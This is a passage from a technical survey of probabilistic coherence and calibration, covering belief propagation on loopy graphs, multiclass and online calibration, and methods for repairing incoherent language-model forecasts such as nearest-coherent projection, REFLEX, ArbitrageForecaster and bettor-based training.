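Belief propagation accounts for some of the dependence. For three standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9 between each pair, it gives each variable a variance of 0.46, which is below the true value of 1 but much closer than mean-field's 0.15. Its means are exact, as Weiss and Freeman proved for normal variables on any graph where the algorithm converges.

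The *walk-sum* account explains why the variances are wrong even though the means are right. It rescales each variable so that its variance would be 1 if the other variables were known. Each link's weight is the correlation between its two variables when the third is known, which is 0.474 here. A walk moves from variable to variable along the links, and its weight is the product of the link weights along the way.

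A variable's variance is the total weight of all walks that start and end at that variable, including the walk of length zero. In the triangle, this total is 6.79. But belief propagation gives the answer for Weiss's unwrapped chain, where a walk from A to B to C to A ends at a different copy of A, so it doesn't count as a return. The algorithm counts only walks that return by retracing their steps, whose weights add up to 3.12. Dividing 3.12 by 6.79 gives the 0.46.

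The calculation of A's mean includes walks that start anywhere and end at A, each multiplied by the evidence at its starting point. Each copy has the same evidence as the original, so the total includes every walk exactly once, even those that go round the loop.

The variances in this example are too small because the missing walks have positive weight. If all three links have a weight of −0.3, belief propagation gives a variance of 1.25, which is larger than the correct 1.16. For true-or-false propositions, as in the earlier triangle, even the means can be wrong, because the mean is the probability itself.

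### When a large graph behaves like a tree

Adding variables can make belief propagation more accurate if the links are sparse and random. In a random graph where each variable has three links on average, the expected number of triangles is about 3³/6 = 4.5, whether the graph has a thousand variables or a million. Almost no variables in a very large graph are therefore near a short loop. Belief propagation becomes exact as the graph grows if distant variables also have almost no influence on one another.

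Some error-correcting codes use graphs of this kind. Take a very long code in which each bit belongs to three randomly chosen checks, and each check requires the sum of six bits to be even. Suppose the channel erases a fraction e of the bits. A check can restore a missing bit if the other five bits are known. Let x be the fraction of messages from bits to checks that still report "unknown". In each round,

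new x = e × (1 − (1 − x)⁵)²

because a bit remains unknown to one check only if the channel erased it and neither of its other two checks can restore it.

If the channel erases 40% of the bits, x falls to zero and belief propagation recovers almost all of them. If it erases 45%, x stops falling at about 0.355 and about 32% of the bits remain unknown. Exact inference could still recover almost all the bits at erasure rates up to about 49%.

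The algorithm fails at 45% because its messages still depend on distant bits. The messages would settle at x = 0 if the bits at the far edge of the tree were known, but they settle at 0.355 when those bits are unknown. The graph still has few short loops, so resembling a tree is not enough for the algorithm to succeed.

Random logical formulas show a similar breakdown. When each clause contains three propositions, calculations from statistical physics suggest that formulas usually have a solution up to about 4.27 clauses per proposition, but belief propagation's probabilities become unreliable at about 3.86. Beyond that point, most solutions belong to a few separate clusters, and distant propositions become dependent.

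These results provide little evidence about a typical set of forecasting questions, because a recession or a war can affect dozens of the questions at once, which creates many short loops.

### Testing joint calibration

Joint calibration requires that, among cases with the same complete forecast, outcomes occur as often as the forecast states. If a question has ten possible outcomes and a model states their probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 92,378 possible forecasts that add up to 1. Collecting 100 cases for each would take more than nine million resolved questions. Ten separate yes-or-no questions, whose probabilities needn't add up to 1, have 11¹⁰ possible forecasts, or about 26 billion.

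A model may use only a small fraction of these forecasts. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) notes that the number of cases needed grows with the number of distinct forecasts a model can give. A model that always gives the same forecast is easy to test but not useful.

Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, prove that no clever test avoids the problem in general. They imagine a model that chooses among an exponentially large set of very different forecasts, and compare two worlds:

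- In one world, nature draws each outcome at random from the forecast, so the model is perfectly calibrated.
- In the other, nature draws an outcome the first time each forecast appears and repeats it whenever that forecast recurs, so the model is badly miscalibrated.

The two worlds cannot be told apart until some forecast appears twice. If the model used 92,378 forecasts equally often, the first repeat would take about 380 questions on average, and one repeat would be weak evidence. The number of questions needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

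Another approach is to raise the error in each cell to a power p before adding the errors up, which reduces the contribution of rare forecasts. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (Bairaktari and Nguyen, 2025) gives an algorithm that, for any p above 1, can correct a model using a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes.

Scoring a model by the largest contribution from any single cell makes the task easier, partly because it gives less weight to errors spread over many cells. Suppose a model uses all 92,378 forecasts equally often, and one outcome's probability is off by 0.5 in every cell. The ordinary calibration error for that outcome is 0.5, but the largest contribution from any single cell is only 0.5 / 92,378, or about 0.000005.

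### Weaker forms of calibration

Most tests check something weaker than joint calibration. *Confidence calibration* concerns only the outcome that the model thinks most likely. Most of the earlier results on question answering measure this. *Class-wise calibration* checks each outcome separately. With ten outcomes and probabilities in steps of 0.1, this requires 110 groups, compared with 92,378 for joint calibration.

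Gopalan and colleagues point out that class-wise calibration can fail as soon as someone adds two probabilities together. Suppose a model labels pictures as a cat, dog, car or boat, and uses these four forecasts equally often:

| Forecast (cat, dog, car, boat) | Actual frequencies | Forecast for "cat or dog" | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
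| 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Pictures given a 0.4 chance of showing a cat show one 40% of the time, because the actual rates in the two groups of such pictures, 0.5 and 0.3, average 0.4. Stated probabilities match observed frequencies in this way for every label. But pictures given a 0.8 chance of showing a cat or a dog always show one of them. A coherence check wouldn't find this error either, because the probabilities in each forecast add up to 1.

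Zhao and colleagues introduced *decision calibration*, which assesses forecasts by how people use them. Suppose a hospital chooses between treatments using a model's probabilities for several skin diseases. The model is decision calibrated for that hospital if the average loss the hospital expects based on the forecasts equals the average loss it suffers. Joint calibration requires this for every possible decision. Limiting the number of actions reduces the data needed to a polynomial amount. Zhao and colleagues' correction method improved decisions in tests on skin lesions and everyday images.

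However, Gopalan and colleagues show that correcting a model in this way is probably computationally hard even for two actions. The difficulty comes from sharp thresholds, such as treating a patient only if the combined probability of several diseases exceeds 30%. They propose a form of calibration that replaces these thresholds with gradual changes. It still covers questions such as "cat or dog", and a tester can check it in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy.

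*Multicalibration* divides up the questions instead of the outcomes, and requires calibration within each group of questions. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on equal numbers of questions about state capitals and academic citations, and is right on 95% of the capitals but only 65% of the citations. It is perfectly calibrated overall but badly calibrated on each subject. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) argues that language models need calibration within groups because their performance varies so much between tasks. The groups may overlap, so a question can belong to both "medicine" and "long prompts". *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that multicalibration is achievable for any collection of sufficiently large groups, with a predictor only slightly more complex than the description of the groups.

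### Calibration with feedback

A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can guarantee approximate joint calibration, even against an opponent who chooses the outcomes to make the forecasts fail. This is consistent with Oakes's result that no distribution is calibrated on every sequence, because the forecaster may choose forecasts at random. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved the guarantee in the 1990s, but the number of days their method needs grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, d.

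*High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) presents a method that, for any fixed accuracy, needs a number of days that grows polynomially with d, the number of possible outcomes. Each day, the method chooses at random between several forecasters, which predict the outcome frequencies from recent periods of different lengths. If the frequencies from a long period predict badly, the outcome frequencies must have changed between the shorter periods. The average entropy of the outcomes within the shorter periods is then lower than their entropy over the long one. Entropy is at most ln d and can't fall below zero, so this can't keep happening at every period length. With L period lengths, the average error is at most about √(ln(d) / L).

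Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, give a simpler and faster method. It averages past outcomes with weights of 1 for the latest, 1/3 for the one before, then 1/5 and so on. After a rainy day, a dry day and another rainy day, the average is (1 + 0 + 1/5) / (1 + 1/3 + 1/5) = 0.78. The method stores each day's average and forecasts one of the stored values, chosen at random with the same weights. After these three days, it would forecast 0.78 with probability 65%, 0.25 with probability 22% and 1 with probability 13%.

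The table gives the rough number of days sufficient for an average error of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents.

| Possible outcomes | Older methods, (1/ε)^d | Peng, d^(1/ε²) | Fishelson and Mohri, d^(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10³⁰⁰ | 10³⁰ |

Fishelson and Mohri's bound also applies to forecasting d yes-or-no events at once. All earlier bounds for this problem were exponential in d. Peng proves that if the permitted error shrinks as d grows, every method needs a number of days that grows faster than any fixed power of d.

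These guarantees have little practical use for language models. Even 10¹⁰ days is about 27 million years. Like Dawid's theorem, the guarantees also assume feedback that a model answering in separate sessions doesn't get. The methods use only past frequencies and ignore what the questions are about.

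## Repairing incoherent probabilities

A program can repair a model's incoherent probabilities by replacing them with the nearest coherent ones. With a suitable definition of "nearest", the new probabilities get a better total score whatever turns out to be true. Researchers have also tried reasoning over a graph of the model's answers, asking the model extra questions, and training it to contradict itself less.

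### Moving to the nearest coherent answers

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 to both an event and its negation. The nearest coherent answers are 0.50 and 0.50. If the event happens, the total squared error of the original answers is 0.40² + 0.60² = 0.52, and that of the repaired answers is 0.50² + 0.50² = 0.50. Both totals stay the same if the event doesn't happen, so the repair lowers the error either way.

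Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that such a repair exists for every incoherent list and every proper scoring rule, as long as the distance matches the rule. Hess and Levine give the matching distance between a coherent probability p and a stated probability q:

distance = [p × s(1, q) + (1 − p) × s(0, q)] − [p × s(1, p) + (1 − p) × s(0, p)]

Here s(1, q) is the penalty for stating q when the event happens, and s(0, q) is the penalty when it doesn't. The formula gives the expected extra penalty for stating q instead of p when p is correct. For the Brier score, it simplifies to (p − q)². The program adds up these extra penalties over all the answers and chooses the coherent list with the smallest total. In every world, the repaired list's penalty is then lower than the original's by at least that total.

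For squared error, the proof is geometric. Let q be the stated list, π the nearest point in the marginal polytope, and w the corner for the world that turns out to be actual. The angle at π between the directions to q and w is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from π toward w would lead closer to q, and the step would stay inside the polytope because the polytope is convex. But π is already the nearest point. It follows that

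|q − w|² ≥ |q − π|² + |π − w|²

The left side is the total squared error of the original answers, and the last term is the total squared error of the repaired answers, so the repair reduces the error by at least |q − π|².

In the earlier example, a model gave 0.90 to rain, 0.80 to a late train and 0.50 to both. The nearest coherent answers are 0.833, 0.733 and 0.567.

| World | Squared error before | Squared error after |
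|---|---|---|
| Rain, late train | 0.300 | 0.287 |
| Rain, punctual train | 0.900 | 0.887 |
| Dry, late train | 1.100 | 1.087 |
| Dry, punctual train | 1.700 | 1.553 |

The guaranteed improvement is 3 × 0.0667² = 0.013. The actual improvement is exactly this much in the first three worlds and eleven times as much in the last.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem concerns only the total error, so a repair can make an individual answer worse. Suppose a model gives 0.90 to an event and 0.40 to its negation, and the event happens. The repair changes the answers to 0.75 and 0.25. The total squared error falls from 0.170 to 0.125, but the squared error on the event itself rises from 0.010 to 0.063.

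A lower squared error also doesn't mean that more answers are on the correct side of one half. Dragonevskiy applied this kind of repair to a small model's answers to 206 groups of related questions. Reconciling statements with their negations raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%, but reconciling two versions of the same question lowered it from 50.0% to about 47%. This can happen if a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.55 in one wording and 0.20 in another. The repair changes both to 0.375, which lowers the total squared error from 0.84 to 0.78 but moves the first answer to the wrong side of one half.

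Recalibrating repaired probabilities can make them incoherent again, so a developer who wants both corrections can recalibrate first and then repair. The repair can only reduce the total squared error of the recalibrated probabilities.

### Choosing a distance

Different distances can give noticeably different repairs. Hess and Levine compare two based on the KL divergence. The *binary KL* distance,

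p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

matches the log score. The *transposed* version swaps p and q.

Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.10, which sum to 1.30. A repair that minimizes binary KL shifts all three log-odds by the same amount, while one that minimizes squared distance subtracts the same amount from each probability.

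| Method | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Squared distance | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| Binary KL | 0.797 | 0.157 | 0.046 |
| Transposed KL | 0.758 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Divide by the total | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.077 |

The squared-distance repair improves the Brier score whichever outcome occurs, but it gives outcome C a probability of zero. If C happens, the log penalty is infinite. A repair that always improves the score under one scoring rule may therefore fail to do so under another.

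Dividing each probability by the total is the simplest repair, but it doesn't always improve the Brier score. Suppose the stated probabilities add up to 1.30 and A happens. Their total squared error is 0.110, and dividing by 1.30 raises it to 0.154. The error rises because dividing takes most of the excess from the largest probability, which was correctly placed on A.

When a model answers the same question twice, binary KL averages the log-odds, and transposed KL averages the probabilities. Answers of 0.90 and 0.50 become 0.75 with binary KL and 0.70 with transposed KL. Hess and Levine show that transposed KL is the natural choice if the answers are frequencies from independent trials. For example, nine successes in ten trials and five in another ten make 14 out of 20, or 0.70. If the numbers of trials differ, the program weights each distance by its number of trials. But two answers from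 one language model are hardly independent trials, so we can't use this argument to choose a distance for them.

### Partial repairs

Finding the nearest coherent list can be too slow when many questions are linked. A program can instead move the answers to the nearest point in a relaxation, a larger set that is easier to check. Dragonevskiy points out that this keeps the guarantee for squared error. The geometric proof requires only that the set be convex and contain every world, and a convex relaxation of the marginal polytope meets both conditions.

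Suppose a model gives every pair among five judges a 0.80 chance of voting differently. A program that checks only groups of three would lower each answer to 2/3, because at most two of any three pairs can differ. The full repair would lower each to 0.60, because at most six of the ten pairs can differ at once. The total squared errors over the ten pairs are:

| Vote | Stated | Partial repair | Full repair |
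|---|---|---|---|
| Three against two | 2.80 | 2.44 | 2.40 |
| Four against one | 4.00 | 3.11 | 2.80 |
| Unanimous | 6.40 | 4.44 | 3.60 |

The partially repaired answers are still incoherent, but they are better than the original answers whichever outcome is true. If the judges split three to two, the partial repair gives almost all the benefit of the full repair.

Loopy belief propagation has no such guarantee because it doesn't compute the nearest point in a set that contains every world. In the earlier graph of four fully linked propositions, the correct probabilities were all 0.50, but the messages could settle at 0.947. If a program replaced each 0.50 with 0.947 and all four propositions were false, the total squared error would rise from 1.00 to 3.59.

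### Repairing beliefs with a graph

Some systems represent a model's answers as a graph and use a solver to decide which answers to change. BeliefBank (2021) used hand-written constraints, such as one statement implying another. ConCoRD (2022) used a language-inference model to detect implications between answers. Both then used a *MaxSAT* solver, which labels each statement true or false so that the total weight of broken constraints is as low as possible.

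*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, which also asks the model for the constraints. REFLEX turns each option of a multiple-choice question into a statement and asks the model for premises that would imply it. It then asks whether the model believes each premise and each implication, and repeats the process for the premises. It adds the negation of every statement as well. The resulting graphs averaged more than 350 nodes per question.

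The penalty for rejecting one of the model's answers increases with the model's confidence in that answer, and the penalty for breaking a rule increases with the model's confidence in that rule. In one example, the model answered that heating ice melts it and that melting ice results in a puddle, but also that heating ice does not leave a puddle. Reversing the last answer removed the conflict with the smallest penalty, and it produced the correct answer.

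These graphs contain loops. For instance, two constraints link a statement and its negation, since at least one must be true and at least one must be false. The loops don't cause double counting, because the solver compares complete assignments instead of passing messages. MaxSAT is hard in the worst case, but the solver found exact solutions for these graphs.

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of science questions, using an 11-billion-parameter model. They measured consistency as the percentage of rules whose conclusions the system labeled true, among those whose premises it labeled true.

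| Question set | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The gain in consistency is expected because the solver's task was to remove violations of these rules. Accuracy hardly changed. The researchers examined 50 wrong answers and attributed about 30% to missing rules and about 30% to false beliefs that the solver had failed to correct. For example, the model gave high confidence to two false statements, that river deltas are reservoirs and that a reservoir can always provide fresh water. It had correctly labeled as false the statement that river deltas can always provide fresh water, but the solver changed that label to true to make it consistent with the other two.

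REFLEX also doesn't produce coherent probabilities. Its penalties define a probability for every world, but it reports only the most probable world, so it labels each statement true or false.

### A game-playing agent

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli et al., 2025) presents GRAIL, an agent that uses belief propagation to play Avalon. Most players in Avalon are Good and try to complete quests, while a hidden Evil minority tries to sabotage the quests.

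The paper illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle in which two of five players are Evil. A quest by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. Each pair must include an Evil player, so the fifth player, Eve, is Good. Smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed to work this out, and the sample answer in the paper gives every player a 0.50 chance of being Evil. That answer is also incoherent, because it implies an average of 2.5 Evil players when there are exactly two.

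GRAIL leaves this reasoning to a factor graph. One factor requires exactly two Evil players. For each player, another factor uses a neural network, trained on more than 100,000 games, that takes the parties, votes and quest results so far and estimates the probability that the player is Evil.

The language model reads the chat and judges whether suspicion of a player should rise, fall or stay the same. GRAIL treats this judgement as uncertain evidence by changing the player's prior from 0.50 to 0.50 + β or 0.50 − β, with β close to zero early in the game and larger later. But players often discuss quest results in the chat, so the language model's judgement may double-count evidence the neural network has already used.

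All the players' factors depend on the same game record, but this doesn't create loops because the record is known. The only factor that connects the hidden roles appears to be the rule about two Evil players. The factors therefore seem to form a tree without loops, although Rahimirad and colleagues call the inference approximate.

The agent's numbers can still be incoherent because it uses *max-product* belief propagation. For each player, this compares the most probable assignment of roles in which the player is Evil with the most probable one in which the player is Good. Calculating an ordinary probability would mean adding up the probabilities of all the assignments of each kind. Before there is any evidence, two of the other five players are Evil, so each has a probability of 0.40. But the most probable assignments of the two kinds are equally probable, so max-product gives 0.50. The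 five beliefs then add up to 2.5 instead of 2, the same error as in the sample answer. Such beliefs can still help an agent rank suspects.

Teams of four GRAIL agents won 75% of their games against four kinds of computer opponent. Teams using the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 won 71% but produced more than ten times as much text. When the language model was small, most of GRAIL's strength came from the graph. With an 8-billion-parameter model, GRAIL still won 75% of its games when the graph did not use the chat.

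In games against people, three GRAIL agents and one human teammate won 67% of 15 games, compared with 27% for teams using OpenAI's o4-mini. With so few games, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). These results show that a graph can improve decisions in a game with known rules, where the designers can write down all the constraints, but forecasting questions rarely come with a complete list of constraints.

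### Asking related questions

The checks that Paleka and colleagues used to measure incoherence can also correct it. Their *ArbitrageForecaster* answers a question in three steps:

1. It writes related questions, such as the negation.
2. It gets a forecast for each question from an ordinary language model.
3. It finds the coherent prices that would give a bettor the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the new price of the original question.

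ArbitrageForecaster's answers can still conflict, because it generates different related questions for each question. Suppose a model gives 0.50 to a question, 0.60 to a paraphrase and 0.70 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster combines 0.50 and 0.60 to give about 0.55 for the original question, and combines 0.60 and 0.70 to give about 0.65 for the paraphrase. Applying the method to its own output reduces such gaps. Paleka and colleagues prove that, for a fixed way of generating the related questions, the conflict between a question and its related questions approaches zero as the method is repeated, if the answers converge to values strictly between 0 and 1.

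They tested the method with GPT-4o-mini on news questions. "Depth 4" means they applied it four times. For total probability, this meant four rounds of correction with new related questions each time. The first two results columns give average guaranteed profits, where lower is better. Without correction, the profit over all ten checks was 0.030 and the Brier score was 0.185.

| Check used for the repair | Profit on that check, before and at depth 4 | Profit on all checks, depth 4 | Brier score, depth 1 | Brier score, depth 4 |
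|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Total probability | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

Each repair improved coherence on the check it targeted. But the negation repair made the forecasts less accurate and less coherent overall, with failures on the conjunction bounds rising from 20% to 65%. Combining the negation and paraphrase repairs still reduced accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.202 at depth 4.

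The theorem of Predd and colleagues doesn't rule out this result. It applies to the total score on the original and related questions, whereas ArbitrageForecaster keeps only the answer to the original. If the model is worse at answering negated questions, combining its answers to a question and its negation will tend to make the answer to the original less accurate. That would explain the result, though the experiment didn't test it directly.

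The total probability repair may have helped because its questions draw on knowledge that the model might not have used in its direct answer. To forecast an election, for instance, the system might ask how likely a recession is, and how likely a candidate is to win with and without one. Averaging several noisy answers could also explain the gain.

Using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question at depth 1. Each further level multiplies the number of calls by 49, so depth 4 would take nearly six million. The researchers estimated that with GPT-4o-mini, each question would cost about $0.02 at depth 1 and $2,500 at depth 4, so they tested only a few combinations.

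### Why next-token training can leave conflicts

Training a model to be coherent would remove the need to repair each answer. Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary next-token training doesn't reliably make a model coherent, even with unlimited data.

Suppose two authors write equal amounts of a model's training text, and one always asserts a claim while the other always denies it. The first author writes formally 80% of the time and casually 20% of the time, and the second does the reverse. A model that predicts the text perfectly will assert the claim in 80% of its continuations of formal passages and 20% of its continuations of casual ones. If a tester asks about the claim in both styles and treats the answers as betting prices, a bettor can sell a bet on the claim at 0.80 and buy the same bet at 0.20. The payouts cancel, leaving a profit of 0.60 on two bets, or 0.30 per unit staked.

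If each author uses their typical style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two prices differ by ρ. More data from the same authors only helps the model learn these probabilities more precisely.

One objection is that the model is rational to give two different probabilities, because in the training text a formal style is evidence that the first author is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that the style stops being evidence when someone uses the model, since a claim is no more likely to be true when a user asks about it formally. Next-token training gives the model no information about which changes of wording a user intends to be irrelevant.

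The reply seems right when a user merely translates or rephrases a question. But other differences in wording can matter, because they can reveal which country or period the user means. The argument also applies only to next-token training. Dragonevskiy seems to go too far in concluding that only a training term that compares contexts can close the gap. Training a model to give the correct answer in both styles would also close it for claims whose truth the developer knows.

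### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy tested such a comparison in a training method called Arbitra. The model states probabilities for related claims, a bettor looks for a guaranteed profit, and training penalises the model by the amount the bettor makes. In the first experiments, the program calculated the best possible bets on a claim and its negation, and on the same claim in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format.

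The first version trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on factual questions with the bettor's penalty. It removed nearly all the conflict between the probabilities of claims and their negations, but two of the four runs collapsed. A collapsed model could keep incoherence low by giving every claim a probability of 0.50, or by giving extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but had little connection to the truth.

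The next version added a calibration term, a Brier penalty on claims whose truth values were available to the program. Another experiment kept this term but removed the bettor.

| Training | Median profit, negation | Mean profit, two formats | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Facts and bettor | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% |
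| Facts and calibration | 0.118 | 0.137 | – |
| Facts, bettor and calibration | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

(The "facts and bettor" row comes from the earlier experiment, which used a stronger coherence penalty. Its own facts-only comparison reached 86.2% accuracy.)

The calibration term alone reduced conflicts over negation but not conflicts between formats, so the bettor seems to have caused the improvement between formats. Training on facts alone made the model more accurate and, if anything, less coherent. The combined method also reduced incoherence in chains of comparisons, a pattern the model had not been trained on. Eight of the method's ten runs passed the stability test.

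Results on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were less clear. The same settings reduced the median negation profit to zero, but one of four runs fell to 51.3% accuracy on facts, close to guessing. A weaker coherence penalty or a stronger calibration term avoided this drop, but each change was tested in only two runs.

A low profit is also harder to interpret at this size. The model was already nearly certain of most answers before this training, so part of its apparent coherence may come from overconfidence. Not every model has this problem, since SmolLM3-3B, from another family, was more certain about real facts than about invented ones.

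Arbitra worked similarly on Phi-3.5-mini. It cut the profit between formats from 0.125 to 0.061, and accuracy rose from 77.6% to 82.2%. All these tests used small models and questions built from templates. The author set success criteria before each experiment but kept them in private files instead of a public registry. Nobody has independently repeated the work.

### Coherent probabilities inside the model

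If a model's activations already contain coherent probabilities, a developer could read them directly instead of correcting its stated answers. Hess and Levine discuss a method by Burns and colleagues that trains a probe without telling it which statements are true. For a statement and its negation, the probe produces probabilities q and r and tries to minimise

(q + r − 1)² + min(q, r)²

The first term measures incoherence. The second rewards certainty, and without it the probe could give 0.50 to everything. The second term doesn't reward truth, however, so the probe gets the same perfect score whether it gives 1 to the statement and 0 to its negation or the reverse.

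Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, looked for a more informative signal in a model's activations. They asked Gemma 2 9B for probabilities of dice rolls, such as the chance of rolling a 5 and the chance of rolling anything else. They trained a network to compress the model's activations for each question into ten numbers and reconstruct the activations from those numbers.

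In some training steps, the network had to flip the sign of the first number and produce the activations for the opposite question. An event and its negation have log-odds of opposite sign, so the researchers converted this number to a probability as if it were a log-odds. They didn't give the network any correct probabilities. On 480 new questions and their opposites, the results were:

| Method | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Mean squared error |
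|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Stated, divided by their total | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from activations | 0.038 | 0.101 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. Dividing the stated probabilities by their total worked about as well and doesn't require access to the activations. These results don't establish Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that a model may hold better probability judgements than it states. Asking about both events in one prompt and letting the model reason before answering improved both accuracy and coherence.

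None of these repairs can show which of two coherent sets of beliefs is correct. As Dragonevskiy notes, a bettor relying on logic alone can't make a guaranteed profit from someone who consistently believes that the earth is flat. A repair can combine information spread across a model's answers, and extra questions may bring out more of it. But if all the answers share a mistake, they may already be coherent and need no repair, and only outside evidence can correct them.
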